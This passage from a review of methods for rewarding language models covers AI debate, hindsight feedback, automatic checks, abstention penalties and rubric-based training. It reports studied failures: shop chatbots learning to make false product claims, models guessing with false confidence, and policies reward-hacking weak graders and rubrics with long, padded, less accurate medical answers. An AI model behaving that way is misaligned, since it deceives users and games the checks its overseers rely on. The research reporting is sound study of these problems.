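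Earlier experiments with the same collection of stories had found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a story and an argument for each answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate, although extracts from the story did. The same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and again found no benefit. Khan and colleagues' judges had longer exchanges and weeks of practice, and the researchers had dropped the weaker candidates, so it is hard to say what explains the different results.

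In two newer studies, judges already had opinions on the questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows accuracy before and after help, except that for Khan and colleagues the first figure is the accuracy of people who had no help.

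| Study | One model argues | Two models debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better each time, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Judging from the reported percentages, Carro and colleagues' debate condition had about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. That group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Having judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

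The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it is wrong half the time by design. In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as debate. Debate is therefore most valuable when a developer cannot assume that the adviser is usually right, for example because training has rewarded it for persuading people.

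Khan and colleagues note that their debaters differed from the judges only in having the text, and that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story. Many real disputes, such as whether a long proof is sound, have no evidence as easy to verify as a quotation.

### Judging after the consequences

The quality of some advice becomes clear only after someone follows it. A rater who judges it earlier has to predict the outcome, and the model's answer influences that prediction. A model can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the rater expect a better outcome, and the second is often easier.

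Feedback given before the outcome is known can reward false promises, as it did in a simulated shop where chatbots learned to make false claims about products. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0. A false "yes" leads the customer to expect about 1 point, the value of a suitable purchase, but receive −1. The lie therefore scores about a point higher than the honest answer if the customer gives feedback before delivery, and a point lower if they give it afterwards.

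Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of following a chatbot's advice, because waiting for real deliveries would be slow and letting people act on bad medical advice would be unethical. A simulated customer decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the requirement, and then chose the better of two conversations. Later, 200 people tried the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

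| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that ratings given at the end of a chat can be misleading. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at that point, although one had served them much worse.

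Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator has no access to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. But it can still exploit the simulator's consistent mistakes. For example, a simulator that doesn't account for the risk of infant botulism from honey might show a baby's cough easing after a spoonful of it. A rater would then approve the dangerous advice more confidently than without the simulation.

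The shop was also unusually easy to simulate, because a table of features determined whether each product was suitable. The consequences of leaving a job or confronting a relative are harder to simulate, because they unfold over years and depend on other people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture such long chains of cause and effect.

### Smaller questions, more time and expert raters

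Developers can also make the rater's task easier without involving another model, for example by asking about single sentences so that raters don't overlook a false statement among true ones. Jain and colleagues did this because it made high-quality reference labels easier to collect. But their unaided raters averaged only about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, or about 13 minutes of work. At that rate, checking a ten-sentence answer would take more than two hours of rater time. This method would also miss an answer that misleads by omission, since each of its sentences may be true.

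More time helps only if raters get enough of it to read the text. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference, but even two minutes is far too short to read a story of about 5,000 words. Khan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 89% on the harder questions in the collection for people who had access to the text.

Expert review is expensive and not always thorough. At the median pace of McAleese and colleagues' contractors, reviewing one response to each of the 33,000 prompts used for InstructGPT would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. These contractors still missed many of the inserted bugs, partly because they made few comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved. Sending experts only the cases the model is unsure about would cost much less. In Jain and colleagues' study, the model's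 least confident verdicts made up about 15% of the sentences. The saving depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of dividing the work between people and a model, and on average the results were slightly worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better.

### Whether help can keep pace

As models improve, their errors become harder to find, but models also get better at helping raters find them. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries grew faster than this difficulty. However, the models could sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw to a rater, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger.

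Persuasive assistants may also mislead raters most easily on the questions where raters most need help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their answers, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. People who were confident of the truth were harder to mislead. The paper suggests that the advantage of true claims over false ones may shrink as models become more persuasive.

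Help that raises a rater's average accuracy can still make the rater less useful. A developer who already has the assistant's verdict needs a person mainly for the questions that the assistant gets wrong. Shi and colleagues' raters were right on about 36% of these questions without help, but on only 21–22% with it. Training on the assisted verdicts would therefore reinforce more of the assistant's mistakes. Asking raters to commit to an answer before they see the advice might preserve some of their independence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

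The most relevant test would be to train one policy on assisted verdicts and another on unassisted ones, then compare how often each is right. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation of their critic but say it was too expensive. Researchers have come closer using language models as judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an LLM judge was right on 65.7% of hard questions after debates between trained models, and on 56.7% after hearing a single trained consultant. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) goes further by using the judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the answers. Adding a turn in which a model criticises each answer reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. It is unclear how well these results apply to human raters, since Carro and colleagues found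 that people and language models responded differently to the same kind of debate.

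## Automatic checks and written criteria in place of overall approval

Critiques, debate and hindsight try to make a person's overall judgement more accurate, and still base the reward on it. Developers can instead reward something narrower, such as passing a test or meeting a criterion. This works well when the test or criterion captures what people want from a response. If it captures only part of that, the model learns to earn the reward without providing the rest, as it does with a learned reward.

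### Rewards from an automatic check

With a verifiable reward, a program scores each response. On a coding task, it runs the policy's code on a series of test inputs and typically gives 1 point if every output is right and 0 otherwise. On a mathematics problem with a known solution, it compares the policy's final answer with the known one. If the policy writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker accepts it only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

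A confident tone or a convincing explanation doesn't change the outcome of these checks, so a model gets no reward for being persuasive. A proof checker can also reliably check proofs that very few people could judge, such as long ones in a specialised field, and its results can be used as a reward in training.

The check covers only the proof itself. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

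A weak automatic check can be as bad a training signal as a hurried rater. The reward that made Wen and colleagues' programs more misleading came from an automatic check that ran only two easy tests per problem. A check can also be too strict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that requires an exact match can reject a valid answer missing from its list of accepted answers.

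### Why grading for correctness rewards guessing

Even an accurate check can teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing when unsure because the usual grading gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than admitting ignorance, and scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a guess might be lucky but a blank guarantees a zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit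 for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is q, the expected score from answering is:

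q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, and "I don't know" always scores 0. The table applies the formula to a model with 30% confidence in its answer.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
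| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper lists the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model initially answers half of the questions on which it is 30% sure, and can't tell which of its guesses are right. At β = 0.125, training with ordinary grading raises the share it answers from 50% to 92%, while training with a penalty of 1 for each error lowers it from 50% to 4%.

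This argument shows an incentive to guess, but not how much guessing the incentive has caused. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause false answers, and a benchmark affects a model only if its developer trains or selects for a high score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence from training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They report that rewarding reasoning models only for correctness often makes them less calibrated, and makes them give more wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

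Damani and colleagues combine the correctness score with the squared penalty for misstated confidence described earlier. If the penalty is simply subtracted from the score, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average when the model states 30% confidence, and −0.40 when it states 100%. The model can still guess, but it scores higher on average if it tells the reader how uncertain the guess is.

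### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Putting the threshold in the prompt is not enough by itself. In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), these models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always declined.

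Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that they responded much more to the wording than to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A developer who saw only the 91% might think the models were abstaining based on how likely they were to be right, when they were mostly responding to the added line.

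Training can do better, but an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the training algorithm adjusts rewards. The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and the other two are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the adjusted rewards are −1 for each wrong answer and +1 for each "I don't know". They are the same with a penalty of 9, so in this case the higher penalty does not train the model to be more careful.

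He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from declining 19% of questions to declining about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest increased from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% target.

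### Rubrics and the people behind them

Many requests have no single right answer for a program to check. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have an LLM judge decide whether a response meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / (weight of all criteria)

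A rubric for the question about honey and a baby's cough might have five criteria of equal weight. The response should advise against honey, mention botulism, suggest extra fluids, say when to see a doctor and reassure the parent. The flat one-sentence warning meets the first two and scores 0.4. A warm answer that recommends honey but meets the other three scores 0.6. The dangerous answer gets the higher score even though every criterion is sensible and the judge has made no mistake.

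Scoring against written criteria still depends on human judgement in two ways. First, someone has to choose the criteria and their weights. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but those in RubricHub, a large collection used for training, are generated automatically from reference answers. A rubric that emphasises supportiveness can reward sycophancy, as Meta found in an experiment with value-based rubrics. Second, developers usually train the models that serve as judges partly on human preferences, so a judge may share raters' taste for answers that look thorough.

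Still, a rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model. A paediatrician could read the honey rubric and see that the first criterion needs much more weight.

### When the model exploits the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effects of training a model on such rewards for a long time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but training did not use its grades.

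Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had just started giving credit for. They counted those that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion as the rubric did.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
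| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These figures cover only new credit, so they do not mean that most of the model's total score was false. A grader that makes random mistakes will also keep giving false new credit after real improvement has stopped, so part of the rise could come from slower progress. But HealthBench scores suggest that the model got worse. Under the weak grader, they peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, while under the strong grader they held up to the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader to about the same extent.

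In 36% of the grader's mistakes, it accepted a response that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the response had only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong grader made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

The panel also consists of language models, so it may have made mistakes too. Its members agreed on 95–97% of criteria, but they could make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and scientific experts, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. Panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader about 75. Since the strong grader matched the experts as well as the panel members did, some of the credit it gave during training and the panel rejected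 may have been deserved. The evidence against the weak grader is stronger, though each result comes from a single training run.

### When the model exploits the rubric

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three panel models preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

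The panel judged without the rubric, but it had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions probably widened the gap. Most patients would want the same standard, though, and the loss of accuracy is a serious fault in medical answers however much weight the judges gave it.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics usually reward. About 90% of the weight in their sample went to criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or look for something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

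*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets a response offset missing the crucial one by meeting several easy ones. When the researchers edited an untrained model's medical answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

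They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
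| Sum of separate criteria, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum of criteria wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

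### Making rubrics harder to exploit

The fifth row of the table shows protocol-level rubrics, the remedy that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets all the criteria in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

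In the honey example, one group of criteria might be advising against honey, suggesting fluids and saying when to see a doctor, and the other might be mentioning botulism and offering reassurance. The dangerous answer doesn't meet every criterion in either group, so its reward falls from 0.6 to 0. The short warning also gets 0, which is a drawback of the method because the model has little to learn from when most responses earn the same reward.

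Grouping recovered a third or more of the lost appropriateness, but the trained model still scored well below the original. Showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall score, a partial return to overall judgement, worked about as well as the more elaborate method. Training the model to imitate written answers from RubricHub worked better than any of these rewards, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness. An LLM judge gave all these scores, though physicians had written the criteria.

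Another remedy is to omit criteria at random during training. A model can learn to open every answer with a neat summary, which satisfies "well organised" whatever the question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no such trick would earn credit every time. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the results.

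Late in training, randomly omitting criteria raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 points on difficult medical questions and 7 on research questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On the research questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points without omission. With half the criteria omitted, it peaked at 69.8% and then fell by 16.4 points. Stopping either run near its peak would have improved the final score more than omitting criteria did.

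Finding the peak normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

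Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a poor response that meets every criterion. If a judge confirms the flaw, another step revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats. In their example, a rubric checks only whether the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent.

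In pairs where one response was known to be better, the repaired rubrics identified it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the same language model wrote the flawed responses, confirmed the flaws and repaired the rubrics, so any flaw it could not recognise would remain after every round. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

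### Where no check exists

Some advice depends on facts that can be checked. For example, a developer can reward a model for correctly answering whether honey is safe for a ten-month-old. But advice about leaving a job depends partly on what the person values, which no program can check. A rubric can give credit for asking about savings or mentioning the risks, but a response can do both and still be bad advice for that person.

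Matters of taste are hard to reduce to criteria for a different reason. A story can have the consistent narrator and surprising ending that its rubric requires and still be dull. Readers' reactions measure the goal more directly here, although they are biased towards familiar text. Even so, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on summed criteria improved appropriateness by 16 points in writing, while reducing it in medicine, science and dialogue. The researchers do not know why. An LLM judge gave these scores, so they do not show whether readers enjoyed the writing more.

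On contested moral and political questions, a developer can check that quotations are genuine and that figures match their sources. A rubric can also require a fair account of the main positions. But someone has to decide which positions to include and whether the question is contested. If the rubric rewards one conclusion, the model learns the opinion of the rubric's author.

Even a purely factual reward involves a value judgement, because someone has to set the penalty for being wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error is likely to do, which depends on the problem, the product and its users. A wrong answer about a baby's medicine can do far more harm than one in a pub quiz. The method developed by He and colleagues lets users set the threshold themselves, which helps only if they know how certain they need the answer to be.
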